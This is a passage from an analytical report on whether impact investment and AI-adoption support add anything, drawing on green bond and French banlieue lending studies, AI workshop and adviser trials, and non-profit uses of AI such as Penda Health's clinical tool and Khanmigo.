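A contract adds something only if it requires the company to do something it otherwise wouldn't. A founder already committed to diagnosis would sign a clause requiring it without changing any plans. The clause could still be useful later, for instance if a bad year tempted the company to turn to billing or a new chief executive had different ideas, but it may not survive a sale. The fund managers who spoke with Roth described exits as a continuing difficulty, because a buyer can close a site in a poor neighbourhood and move the work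 elsewhere.

### Green bonds

The clearest evidence of relabelling comes from green bonds, which companies and public bodies sell to investors with a promise to spend the money on environmental projects. In *Green Bonds*, Lam and Wurgler (2024) traced how American issuers used the money from their first green bond. They could trace it with confidence for 60 companies ($33 billion raised) and 95 public bodies such as cities, water authorities and school districts ($8.6 billion raised).

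| What the money did | Companies | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Refinanced ordinary debt | 30% | 45% |
| Bought a green asset from another owner | 3% | 2% |
| Expanded a project already under way | 32% | 26% |
| Started a new project of a familiar kind | 33% | 25% |
| Started a project with a clearly new green feature | 2% | 2% |

Lam and Wurgler counted it as new when the drug company Amgen used part of its bond to begin replacing its sales staff's petrol cars with electric ones. They did not count ADI's environmentally certified headquarters as new, because the semiconductor company already had a research building in Ireland with the same certificate.

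Lam and Wurgler compare each project with what the same issuer had done before, which is easier to observe than what it would have done without the bond. The 2 per cent is therefore not the share of the money that was additional. An energy company might not have built its tenth wind farm without green investors, even though it had built others before. Conversely, Amgen might have bought its electric cars with ordinary debt. Lam and Wurgler say that issuing a green bond does not cause the project, since most issuers can and do raise money in other ways.

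Refinancing is harder to defend. If a town has already built a treatment plant, replacing the old loan with a green one doesn't make the water any cleaner. It might still help if green investors accepted lower interest, because the town could spend the savings on something else. When public bodies sold matching green and ordinary bonds on the same day, the interest was identical in 13 of 20 cases and trivially different in the other seven. Investors didn't pay more for green bonds that funded newer kinds of project, and green bond funds didn't favour them either. Issuers therefore have little financial reason to do anything new.

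Researchers also disagree about whether green bonds reduce emissions. Caroline Flammer (2021) reported that companies cut their emissions after issuing green bonds, and ElBannan and Löffler (2024) found the same, but Aswani and Rajgopal (2025) found no such fall. In *The carbon footprint of green bonds*, Pyrgiotakis, Sette and Diaz-Rio Varez (2025) argue that the findings conflict because all three studies measured the emissions of whole companies. In their European sample, the money from a green bond averaged only 3 per cent of the issuer's size, so even an excellent project would hardly affect the company's total emissions.

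Pyrgiotakis and colleagues looked at individual projects instead, using a database of 280 bonds that European companies issued between 2017 and 2023. Two of the three researchers work for MainStreet Partners, which supplied the project data. For every €1 million invested, the average bond's projects emitted about 27 tonnes of carbon dioxide and avoided about 271. The researchers calculated the avoided emissions by estimating what emissions would have been without the project, for example if customers had taken their power from the local grid.

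This is good evidence that the projects are useful. It is weaker evidence that the bonds made them happen, because a company that would have built the same wind farm with an ordinary loan still gets credit for it. Pyrgiotakis and colleagues partly address this by excluding the share of each project that other finance had already covered, which removes some of the refinancing. They also found that green bond issuers were less likely to have sold conventional bonds before, which suggests that green bonds don't simply replace conventional ones. But a company that has never sold a bond may still have been able to borrow from a bank.

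They also repeated the comparison of whole companies and, like Flammer, found that emissions fell after a company issued a green bond. Emissions fell only among smaller issuers, although larger issuers had the better projects. Flammer had already warned that the bonds are too small to explain the fall, which more likely reflects a company's wider commitment to cutting emissions. If so, a green bond would help identify companies that are trying to cut emissions, just as an impact fund's portfolio may help identify companies with good intentions.

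Lam and Wurgler's criticism about additionality still stands for the United States, but Europe may be different. Pyrgiotakis and colleagues cite work by Brehmer and co-authors that found high additionality among European issuers, particularly banks.

### Loans in the French banlieues

Flammer has also studied a case in which the money probably did go to places that lacked it. *Impact Investing in Disadvantaged Urban Areas* (Boulongne, Durand and Flammer, 2022) examines loans to businesses in the banlieues, the poor districts of French cities. In 2012 unemployment in these districts was 24.2 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent elsewhere in the same cities.

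Businesses in the French banlieues have more trouble borrowing. In a survey of 17,572 small and medium-sized French firms, medium-term bank loans paid for 28.7 per cent of investment in the banlieues and 33.4 per cent elsewhere. Banlieue owners made up most of the difference with their own money. Banks might simply be turning down weaker businesses.

In an experiment, Boulongne and colleagues asked working professionals to act as loan officers and showed them descriptions of businesses that were identical except for the address. The participants were less likely to lend to the business in a banlieue. In another version, an ordinary banlieue business had about the same chance of a loan as a business elsewhere with lower potential. The loans were hypothetical, but the experiment rules out differences in quality as the reason for the participants' choices.

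If banks do the same, they turn down good businesses that a lender who ignores location could finance. Boulongne and colleagues tested this using records from a French state investment bank, which they call Public Bank to keep its name confidential. The bank has instructions not to discriminate by location and prices its loans the same way everywhere. They compared 634 banlieue firms that borrowed from it between 2000 and 2014 with 5,237 borrowers elsewhere in the same cities.

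In the three years after the loan, employment grew by 6.5 to 9.2 percentage points more in the banlieue firms. Their return on assets (profit relative to what a firm owns) improved by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points more. Much of the extra hiring was for white-collar jobs, and both women and men benefited. The gains were similar when Boulongne and colleagues compared each banlieue firm with a matched borrower in the same city and industry.

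Public Bank did not lend at random, so it may have chosen unusually promising firms in the banlieues. The figures also compare one group of borrowers with another, so they measure how much more a loan achieved in a banlieue than elsewhere, not its total effect. Even so, the experiment, the survey and the loan records all fit the same explanation, and most evidence on additionality is less consistent.

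Public Bank usually lends alongside a private bank, euro for euro, so most of its loans would count as adding nothing under the co-investment test. That would be correct if the private bank had been willing to lend the full amount, but it may have agreed to lend in a banlieue only because Public Bank took half the risk. To find out, a researcher would need to know what private banks offered these firms before Public Bank became involved.

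### How to tell the cases apart

Many green bond issuers could already borrow, and the green label did not make borrowing noticeably cheaper. A sound business in a banlieue, however, may have been short of money because of its address. So a funder who wants to know whether an investment adds anything should first check whether the company has other offers of funding. If it has none, the funder should check that the reason is something other than the company's weakness, such as prejudice.

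An AI fund can't assume that it has found neglected companies just because it has invested in a poor district. Lerner and colleagues found that American companies in disadvantaged areas did not grow faster after an impact investment than companies elsewhere, and their productivity improved less. The French results suggest that they should have done better on both measures if impact investors had been funding good businesses that others had unfairly rejected. The comparison is rough, because the American companies sold shares and the French ones took out loans.

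Finding promising businesses takes work. Public Bank has 43 regional offices, and Impact Partners, a French fund that invests in the banlieues, told Boulongne and colleagues that it had to develop its own ways of locating such businesses because there was no proper register of them. Miller Center's *True Cost of Impact First Investing* (2026) examines eight organisations that put impact ahead of returns and make small, flexible investments with a lot of practical help. The organisations manage $197.2 million across 362 deals, or about $545,000 per deal, and the report argues that nobody adequately pays for the cost of this approach. The loss that Oehmke and Opp's theory requires may therefore come from the cost of searching and advising, even when the investment itself earns a normal return.

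If the company does have other offers, the impact investor needs to provide something the other investors would not. That could be cheaper money with conditions attached, as in Oehmke and Opp's model, or more time. The extra months before an exit in Cole and colleagues' data could matter a great deal to a diagnosis company whose other investors would push it into billing after a slow first year. An impact investor who joins on the same terms as everyone else and would leave at the same time is in much the same position as the buyer of a refinanced green bond.

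Co-investment is of little use in judging the People-First AI Fund or Claude Corps, because they mostly support charities. Lam and Wurgler's approach is easier to apply, since a funder only has to ask what AI a charity was already using. Spending a grant on a subscription the charity was already paying for would count as refinancing. StriveTogether's plans for its network would count as expanding an existing project. A charity's first AI project would rank highest, although the charity might have started it without the grant.

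## Whether money and training make organisations adopt AI

The chance that an organisation will adopt AI without support (p0 in the formula for the net effect) is probably rising. *AI adoption and workforce change in SMEs* (Etheridge, Bharier and Morais, 2026) found that more than half of the small and medium-sized British firms surveyed were using AI in early 2026, up from about a third in 2025. Most used general tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot. Presumably few needed a support programme to start.

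The extra adoption that support causes is p1 − p0, where p1 is the chance of adoption with support and p0 is the chance without it. Estimates of p0 vary widely. The Mayor of London's *Mayor unveils £12m AI support package* (2026) reports that fewer than one in six small and medium-sized firms use AI. This figure may differ from other estimates because it covers different firms or counts a more serious kind of use.

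A funder who counts only the organisations that end up using AI can't tell how many adopted it because of the programme. Suppose a programme spends $10,000 on each of 100 organisations, and 70 end up using AI. If 50 would have adopted it anyway, the programme caused 20 adoptions at $50,000 each. If only one in six of the 100 would have adopted it anyway, the programme caused about 53, at roughly $19,000 each.

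### Access, skills and knowing where AI fits

An organisation may fail to adopt AI because it can't get the tools, its staff lack the skills, nobody knows where AI would help in its work, or it has privacy or security concerns. Free credits solve only the first of these problems. In a survey of workers at small American businesses, reported by Trade & Industry Development, 47 per cent said privacy or security concerns were a barrier, 41 per cent said it was unclear how AI applied to their business, and the same share pointed to a skills gap.

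Help to Grow: Digital, a British scheme for ordinary business software, shows the risk of relying on discounts to increase adoption. According to the UK government, the scheme offered 100,000 small and medium-sized firms free advice and vouchers for up to half the cost of approved software, to a maximum of £5,000. Computing's *Why did 'Help to Grow Digital' fail?* reports that 1,507 firms applied, 1,377 received a voucher and only 830 used it. Those 830 firms were less than 1 per cent of the target, and two in five firms with a voucher did not use it. The UK government's final report lists one-to-one expert advice as a future addition, but the scheme closed to applications in February 2023, two years early.

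The parallel with AI credits is loose. Firms had to pay the other half of the price and choose from a short list of products, whereas an organisation can accept free credits and never use them.

### An experiment with 515 startups

The best evidence on the value of knowing where AI fits comes from a field experiment with 515 high-growth startups in an online accelerator at INSEAD, a business school (Kim, Kim and Koning 2026, *Mapping AI into Production*). According to a summary by Buteau, every company received about $25,000 in credits and software from OpenAI, Google Cloud and others, ten times the value of the Claude access that comes with a Claude Corps fellow. Every company could also attend a three-hour technical class each week.

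The researchers randomly chose 255 of the companies for an extra hour-long weekly workshop on how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Examples included FazeShift, which had automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers, and Gamma, where a single product manager could keep releasing new features without an engineering team. The other 260 companies spent the hour on ordinary startup skills, such as working out who their customers were.

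Kim and colleagues wanted to test what they call the mapping problem, the difficulty of discovering where AI creates value in a firm's work. Most people start by speeding up a task they already do, such as drafting emails. But if the next step in the process is slow, the organisation gets no faster. A legal aid charity that uses AI to halve the time it spends on client intake will help no more people if its lawyers are already fully booked. To help more people, it has to save the lawyers' time or give them different work.

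The workshops had large effects over the ten weeks of the programme:

| Outcome | Companies in the AI workshops, relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 44% more (2.7 extra) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Launched a product | 4.7 percentage points more likely |
| Gained paying customers | 18% more likely (11 percentage points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less (about $220,000) |
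| Demand for labour | No change |

The extra uses were mainly in product development and strategy. Both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and sales drafts, which suggests that founders find those uses without help. In *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes one startup that built an AI system to classify contracts, check compliance and price bids. The startup hired no technical staff and went from no revenue to $40,000 and four paying customers during the programme.

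### What the startup experiment measured

Buteau concludes from these results that access is not the bottleneck, which goes further than the design allows. Both groups had credits, tools and technical training, so the experiment measures what information adds for firms that already have access. Companies in the AI workshops found about nine uses each, and those outside them found about six. Kim and colleagues had no group without credits and training, so we can't tell how many of those six uses depended on them. Credits and training together added more than the workshops if startups without them would have found two uses, but added nothing if those startups would have found six. Information about reorganising around AI would also be of little use to a firm that couldn't afford AI.

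The experiment also gives almost no information about p1 − p0 when adoption is measured as yes or no. The trial's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), shows that at least half the companies already reported three or more uses of AI before the programme began. The workshops led existing adopters to use AI more widely. These companies resemble StriveTogether, which already analyses data with AI, rather than a food bank with no AI experience.

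Some of the 44 per cent may reflect how founders answered the questions. The workshops urged them to look for uses of AI, and the researchers then asked them each week how many they had found. *The Mapping Problem*, a close reading of the paper by the blogger thinkingaides, says that two people independently checked every answer and removed duplicates. But one of the uses that counted was drafting answers for an accelerator application, which has little to do with running a business.

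Founders reported their own revenue too, though encouragement alone is unlikely to have led them to report nearly twice as much. The revenue result also calls for caution because the registration lists revenue as a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and whether the company was still operating six months later. Ten weeks is also too short to show whether the gains last, and the companies may have taken some of the extra revenue from competitors.

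Kim and colleagues estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26 per cent. Compounded over 2.7 extra uses, that comes to almost the whole 1.9-fold difference, because they assume that the workshops raised revenue only by increasing the number of uses. But founders also heard about new business models and may have changed their prices or customers. So a funder can't count on 26 per cent more output from each use of AI that a charity adds.

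The researchers also did not measure the quality of the work. The blogger at thinkingaides worries about a startup that used an AI agent as its clinical affairs specialist to plan trials, because a misreading of the regulator's guidance could go unnoticed. Such an error might not affect revenue within ten weeks, but for a charity that gives medical or legal help, it would matter more than the number of tasks completed.

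### A few large winners

The revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. The highest-earning companies in the workshop group earned much more than the highest-earning companies in the other group, and the gap was smaller between companies lower in the two rankings. Buteau reports some benefit at all levels.

A few firms can raise the average a lot. Suppose ten startups would each earn $10,000 without the workshops, but with them nine still earn $10,000 and one earns $100,000. Total revenue rises from $100,000 to $190,000, or 1.9 times as much, although nine of the ten founders gained nothing. The blogger at thinkingaides also noticed a chart showing that 46.6 per cent of companies in the workshop group had any revenue, compared with 48.1 per cent in the other group. If those figures describe the end of the programme, the workshops did not increase the number of companies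 earning money, and all of the difference came from companies earning more.

An effect like this will be hard to measure in a small programme. If one organisation in ten makes a very large gain, a programme with seven organisations, like the Agency Fund's 2026 round, has a 48 per cent chance of including none of them. It might then appear to have failed, whereas a single very large gain might make it appear to have transformed every organisation. A programme with 400 organisations, such as Claude Corps, would include about 40 with very large gains on average, so it could estimate the average effect much better.

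Charities may not be able to produce winners of the same size. A software company can sell to many more customers at little extra cost, but a clinic needs more nurses to treat more patients. Dollar For is closer to the software company, because AI might allow it to process many more applications for medical debt relief without hiring in proportion. Funders who want large gains might look for organisations like this, whose main work is processing information.

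Past success alone probably doesn't predict which startups will benefit most. According to thinkingaides, the experiment found no larger gains among startups that were already doing well or had technical founders. This is compatible with gains among the companies that ended at the top, because they did not necessarily start there.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier trial that produced a very different pattern. In 2023, the researchers recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, from poultry farms to internet cafés. They gave half of them free access to a WhatsApp assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners received business guides from the International Labour Organization, but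 only one person in the study mentioned the guides when describing changes to their business.

Of the 322 owners with the assistant, 275 used it at least once. But the typical owner sent only about nine messages in roughly two months, despite regular reminders. Access clearly led owners to try AI, but it is doubtful that many adopted it for regular use.

Otis and colleagues found no average effect on revenue and profit. They estimated a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so they could not rule out a modest benefit. Among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, those with the assistant did about 8 per cent worse than those without it, but among the stronger businesses, those with it did about 15 per cent better. The harm is better established than the benefit, because the confidence interval for the stronger businesses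 just includes zero.

Owners of stronger and weaker businesses asked similar questions and got similar advice. When Otis and colleagues trained a model to predict an owner's group from the owner's messages, it did no better than chance. But the two groups acted on different advice. Weaker businesses with the assistant were 11.8 percentage points more likely than weaker businesses without it to mention discounts or advertising, from a base of 39 per cent. A discount that attracts no new customers lowers revenue. Stronger businesses were more likely to choose something specific to their situation, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new car wash detergent.

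The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports much the same results, with a loss of nearly 10 per cent for the weaker businesses. Models have improved greatly since 2023, and a newer assistant might ask about a shop's costs before suggesting a discount, so the 8 or 10 per cent loss is a poor forecast of the effect an AI adviser would have today. Choosing among plausible suggestions is probably still difficult, particularly for someone who doesn't know what information the assistant lacks.

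David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise as well as access to AI, and that some evidence suggests human coaches can help fill that gap. Holtz estimates that the assistant costs only a few dollars per person once developers have built it. Adding a coach would cost far more. The Agency Fund, which helped pay for the Kenyan trial, now offers its grantees the more expensive kind of help, from specialists who join their teams.

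The two experiments can't be compared directly, because one gave small businesses an AI adviser and the other gave case studies to startups that had ample access to AI. But they suggest that a funder who only gives out credits should expect little effect on average, and that credits will matter even less as prices fall. Weak organisations may do worse with an adviser whose suggestions they can't judge than with no adviser.

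The Kenyan results also give funders a reason to favour organisations that are already well run, because these may be better at rejecting bad advice. However, more of them would probably have adopted AI anyway.

### If companies need less capital

The startups in the AI workshops sought about $340,000 in outside capital on average, compared with about $560,000 for the others. If AI lets a company grow with less money, investors have less to offer it, and an hour of good examples each week might achieve more than a larger investment.

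This figure calls for some caution because it measures how much investment founders expected to need, not how much they raised. The workshops may also have directly changed founders' views on fundraising, since one case study was about Ranger, a company that had used AI to delay its need for venture capital. At the top of the distribution, companies from the workshops had larger gains in investment as well as revenue. Investors may have wanted to back the best of them even if those companies needed the money less.

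The model of Oehmke and Opp from the second section can illustrate how a lower need for capital would reduce the grant a company needs. The founder of the software company already committed to diagnosis had 30 to spend and needed a grant of 20 to build five units. Suppose training in AI raises the profit per unit from 6 to 8. Each unit then takes 8 of the founder's own money instead of 10, so a grant of 10 is enough.

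If AI also raises the profit on billing from 10 to 12, a company that prefers billing still earns 4 more per unit from it than from diagnosis. A fund that wants the company to build five units of diagnosis must therefore still lose 20. The fund may also find the company harder to influence, because a founder who needs less money has less reason to accept an investor's conditions or sell voting shares.

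So training could replace some of the investment that helps committed companies grow, but it can't replace paying a company to change its product. It might make that change more expensive, if AI helps more with billing than with diagnosis. For charities, the alternative to training is grants, and the startup experiment is less informative about that choice. A charity that could do the same work with less money would probably use the savings to help more people, so its demand for grants need not fall.

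### Trials under way

Several registered trials should give better estimates of how support affects adoption. A British trial tests access to an AI tool separately from continuing help. Aristidou and colleagues (2025), in *AI Adoption*, planned half-day workshops for 300 to 400 small and medium-sized firms in December 2025. About 200 firms receive only the workshop, 50 also receive a professional AI tool free for a year, and another 50 receive the workshop, the tool and nine months of free consulting. If the firms given the tool without consulting do no better than those given only the workshop, that would be strong evidence against relying on credits.

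The groups are small, however. If half of the workshop-only firms adopt AI, the free tool would have to raise adoption by roughly 20 percentage points for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The trial could easily miss a smaller one. The firms also all signed up because they were interested in AI, and the workshop helps each of them draw up an AI action plan, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, so their p0 is probably high. The study runs until the end of 2027.

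In *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, Balmaceda and Ronconi (2025) invited half of about 900 owners of very small businesses in Chile to a short online course on using AI for tasks such as marketing and record-keeping. The other half serve as a comparison group and get no support until after the final survey, six months later. The researchers ask whether the owners use AI and how much. They planned the final survey for around April 2026, but the registry lists no results.

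Balmaceda and Ronconi warned that few people might take the course. Low take-up shrinks the effect of an offer even when the course works. If one in five people accept, and the course makes those people 30 percentage points more likely to adopt AI, the offer raises adoption by only 6 points across everyone invited. Offering a free online course may still be good value, because the people who decline cost almost nothing. A programme that pays for staff or premises in advance wastes more money when few people accept.

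The Czech trial of AI Klub, a workshop series on tools such as ChatGPT and Canva, lost many interested firms before it offered them any workshops. Pereira-Lopez and colleagues (2025) report in *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* that 307 firms expressed interest, 195 completed the first survey and 168 entered the experiment. The trial's findings will apply to firms persistent enough to complete the sign-up process. The workshops were due to finish in February 2025, and the registry lists no paper.

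A larger trial in Tanzania compares recorded training with access to an AI assistant. In *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana (2026) randomly divided 3,000 people into four groups. One received recorded lessons about credit, one could ask an AI assistant questions by voice over the phone, one was supposed to have both, and one had neither. The combined group had much less access to the assistant because of its place in the phone menu, so the researchers will focus on the groups with only one kind of support. Innovations for Poverty Action, which is running the final survey, expects results in 2027.

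In *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, Anderson and colleagues (2026) are giving entrepreneurs in Kampala an AI mentor designed to help them understand their customers. The idea is similar to the Kenyan one, but this mentor has a narrower purpose, which might leave owners with fewer bad suggestions to choose from.

The British government is also evaluating a fund that paid part of the cost of AI training at small professional firms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026) covers how the fund operated and the firms' starting position. A later phase will assess the fund's effect on the firms.

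### Carrying the results over to charities

None of these trials focuses on charities, and the startup experiment's results apply to them only in part. Charity directors probably overlook good uses of AI, as the startup founders did, since they have no obvious advantage in spotting them and have fewer competitors to copy. But founders of young companies can redesign their work within days, while a charity may first need agreement from its board, from staff who fear for their clients' privacy, and from a funder whose grant specifies how the work is done.

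The workshops also reached people with the authority to act on what they learned. A Claude Corps fellow is at the start of a career and new to the organisation. The fellow may see that a charity should merge two teams or stop collecting half its data, but cannot order either change. Much will depend on the fellow's supervisor at the host organisation and on whether the director takes an interest. But a fellow has a year instead of ten weeks, and can build tools as well as suggest them.

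Anthropic could add workshops like INSEAD's to Claude Corps at little cost, showing the directors of host charities how similar organisations have reorganised their work. If it offered the workshops to a random half of the hosts at first, Social Finance could measure how much the examples add to the effect of a fellow and free credits. The examples would have to come from charities, because an example about collecting customers' payments would not help a food bank much.

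## What mission-driven organisations use AI for

Mission-driven organisations mostly use AI for the same office work as ordinary firms, such as drafting and summarising. This weakens the case for steering, but the same use of AI can benefit different people in different organisations. If a bank and a food bank each save an hour by drafting a letter with AI, the benefit to society depends on how they use that hour.

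### What ordinary firms do with AI

The best figures on ordinary American firms come from the US Census Bureau's regular business survey. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those firms, 52 per cent used it in sales and marketing, 45 per cent in strategy and 41 per cent in IT. Most used it in three functions or fewer.

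Bonney and colleagues received roughly 117,000 responses to their survey of businesses, though only about one business in ten answered. Production, distribution and buying supplies were among the least common uses of AI. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85 per cent reported using it for writing or editing, 50 per cent for finding information and 47 per cent for analysing documents.

### Wide but shallow use in charities

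AI use is much higher in surveys of non-profits. NonProfit PRO's *Nonprofit AI Adoption Hits 92%, But Only 7% See Major Impact* describes a late-2025 survey of 346 non-profits. Imagine Canada found that 80 per cent of its Canadian respondents used AI in some way.

The 92 per cent figure is weak evidence that charities are far ahead of firms, because it counts any charity that uses AI "in some capacity", even one where a single employee sometimes asks ChatGPT to shorten a letter. People who are interested in AI are also more likely to answer a survey about it, and one of the two organisations behind the figure, Virtuous, sells fundraising software. The Census Bureau's question has also changed over time. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), it covered only AI used in producing goods or services until November 2025, when the bureau broadened it to any business function.

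The surveys agree more closely that most non-profits do little with AI. Half of Imagine Canada's respondents use it for three or fewer activities, much like the 57 per cent of American firms that use it in three or fewer functions. *Choosing Your AI Path* (Wong, Brine and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 917 non-profit leaders and staff by Bridgespan, a consultancy for non-profits, and NTEN, a non-profit technology network. More than half use AI to summarise documents, do research or help with administration. But of the 722 who answered a question about integration, only 4 per cent said AI was a meaningful part of how their organisation works. The true rate of AI adoption is probably between 4 and 92 per cent, a range too wide to be much help in estimating p0.

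Using AI for fundraising is less common than using it for drafting. Mansfield (2026), who edits the website Nonprofit Tech for Good, reports that most non-profits don't yet use AI to raise funds.

Ali, Ahmed and colleagues interviewed 15 technology leaders for *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025), 11 of them in environmental organisations, three in humanitarian ones and one in development. Nine described using AI for internal efficiency, such as summarising minutes, seven for analysing data, and six for outside communication, such as donor updates. One organisation has a use for AI that few ordinary firms would have. It screens hundreds of building applications against maps of protected areas, and has caught construction around forests and water bodies.

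Five of the 15 discussed AI in the most critical part of their mission, such as identifying wildlife in photographs or responding to emergencies. Some of the five were explaining why it didn't suit them, so this count overstates its use. Humanitarian staff work with patchy information that changes quickly, and one worried about missing vulnerable groups altogether. Organisations mostly used AI for this critical work in pilot projects, with close human supervision. The sample is small and mostly international organisations, so the counts may not hold for local organisations such as food banks.

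Some newer non-profits put AI at the centre of their service. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that 13 of 247 applicants to Fast Forward, an accelerator for technology non-profits, called themselves AI-powered in 2024, compared with nearly half in 2025. Some of that increase is presumably relabelling, since applicants have an obvious reason to mention AI.

### When saved hours reach the people served

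In the Bridgespan and NTEN survey, 59 per cent of American respondents said AI had improved staff time and efficiency, but only a little over a quarter said it had extended the reach or scale of their services. Among respondents outside the United States, the figures were 72 and 42 per cent. These are respondents' own impressions, but the gap between efficiency and reach is what one would expect if many of the saved hours are spent on internal work.

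Community Rebuilders, a housing charity in Michigan, gave Microsoft's Copilot to about 60 staff. According to Wong and colleagues, the charity saves more than 15 hours a week during fundraising campaigns and uses the time to call major donors and plan with programme staff. Homeless people benefit if the calls bring in money for housing. If the donors would otherwise have given to another housing charity, the calls mostly shift money from one charity to another.

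Akshaya Patra, which feeds 2.35 million children a day in India, has automated its attendance and meal records. Its technology partner reports that this saves 4,403 days of staff time a year across 2,509 schools, or less than two days per school. The charity could buy more food if it needs fewer clerks, but the children may benefit very little if the time saved is scattered in ten-minute pieces across thousands of people.

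Like the legal aid charity with fully booked lawyers, these charities will help more people only if AI saves money or the time of the staff whose availability limits the service. Managers also have to put the savings into the service, which is easy to forget because saved time can go into longer meetings without anyone deciding that it should. A funder could ask applicants what they will do more of with the savings and which member of staff will do it.

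Using AI in the service itself avoids this problem, but errors can do more harm than an embarrassing mistake in a newsletter. Mobile Pathways, an immigration charity with a budget of about $1 million, gives legal aid workers an AI tool that summarises a client's case from government records. More than 80 per cent of users say they understand cases better. That is encouraging, but an error in a summary could affect someone's right to stay in the country.

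### AI Consult at Penda Health

Few mission-driven adopters have measured what AI does for the people they serve. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, is the best example of one that has. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult runs inside the patient record and checks an officer's notes during the visit, but the officer makes every decision. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell means there is advice, and a red warning stays on screen until the officer acknowledges it.

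The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or about one error avoided for every 18 visits, and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8 per cent in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. All but one of the 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used.

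The Gates Foundation paid for a later randomised trial. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

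Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the group without it. These raw rates are misleading because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the AI reduced the odds of failure by 23 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase. That is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could be zero.

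The trial could reliably detect only an effect as large as halving the failure rate, from 2 to 1 per cent. Detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital stays would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest during a visit in which she says AI Consult helped her. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, which Njeri says she would have missed on any other day. An infant sent home with that defect might still have seemed well two weeks later.

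There is stronger evidence that the tool improved clinical notes. A panel of family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of this improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The reduction in errors that Korom and colleagues reported was also measured from notes, so the same doubt applies. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in malaria treatment, antibiotic prescribing for fever, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition, although several of those comparisons involved few patients.

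Officers often didn't take the advice. The panel rated 92 per cent of 1,000 red warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed about a fifth of the warnings completely and ignored nearly a quarter.

The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. If the estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 is right, Penda pays the AI company $8 for each failure it avoids. That is cheap, though it excludes the cost of building the tool and training staff.

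Penda was a hard place to show that AI improves care because its care was already good. A few years earlier, a simpler system of reminders and other improvements had raised its adherence to national guidelines from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards might gain more. Funders who select the clinics best able to install such a tool may therefore be selecting those with the fewest errors left to correct. Penda chose OpenAI's model before OpenAI offered it free computing credits and technical advice, so the offer didn't cause the choice.

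### An AI tutor in Tennessee

Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons, has an AI tutor called Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades had their usual sessions, which often included maths software without an AI tutor. The Smith Richardson Foundation, two Canadian research councils and the research centre J-PAL funded the study.

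In a randomised trial of Khan Academy, which the organisation didn't design or run, pupils in the grades chosen for the programme gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in maths over a school year. For pupils who took part for the whole of the second year, the estimated gain was 0.14. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, prefers the second figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. That figure is more relevant to a school that can keep pupils in the programme, but the first is a better guide to what happens when a district introduces it.

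Neither figure isolates the effect of the AI. Earlier research found similar gains from practising on Khan Academy without Khanmigo, and pupils didn't use the tutor much. Almost all of them tried it, but the typical pupil sent it messages on only a third of practice days, and in 17 per cent of the sessions where they made a mistake. Only one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. At about $15 per pupil per year the programme may be good value, but the gains seem to come more from maths practice than from AI. Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor to start automatically.

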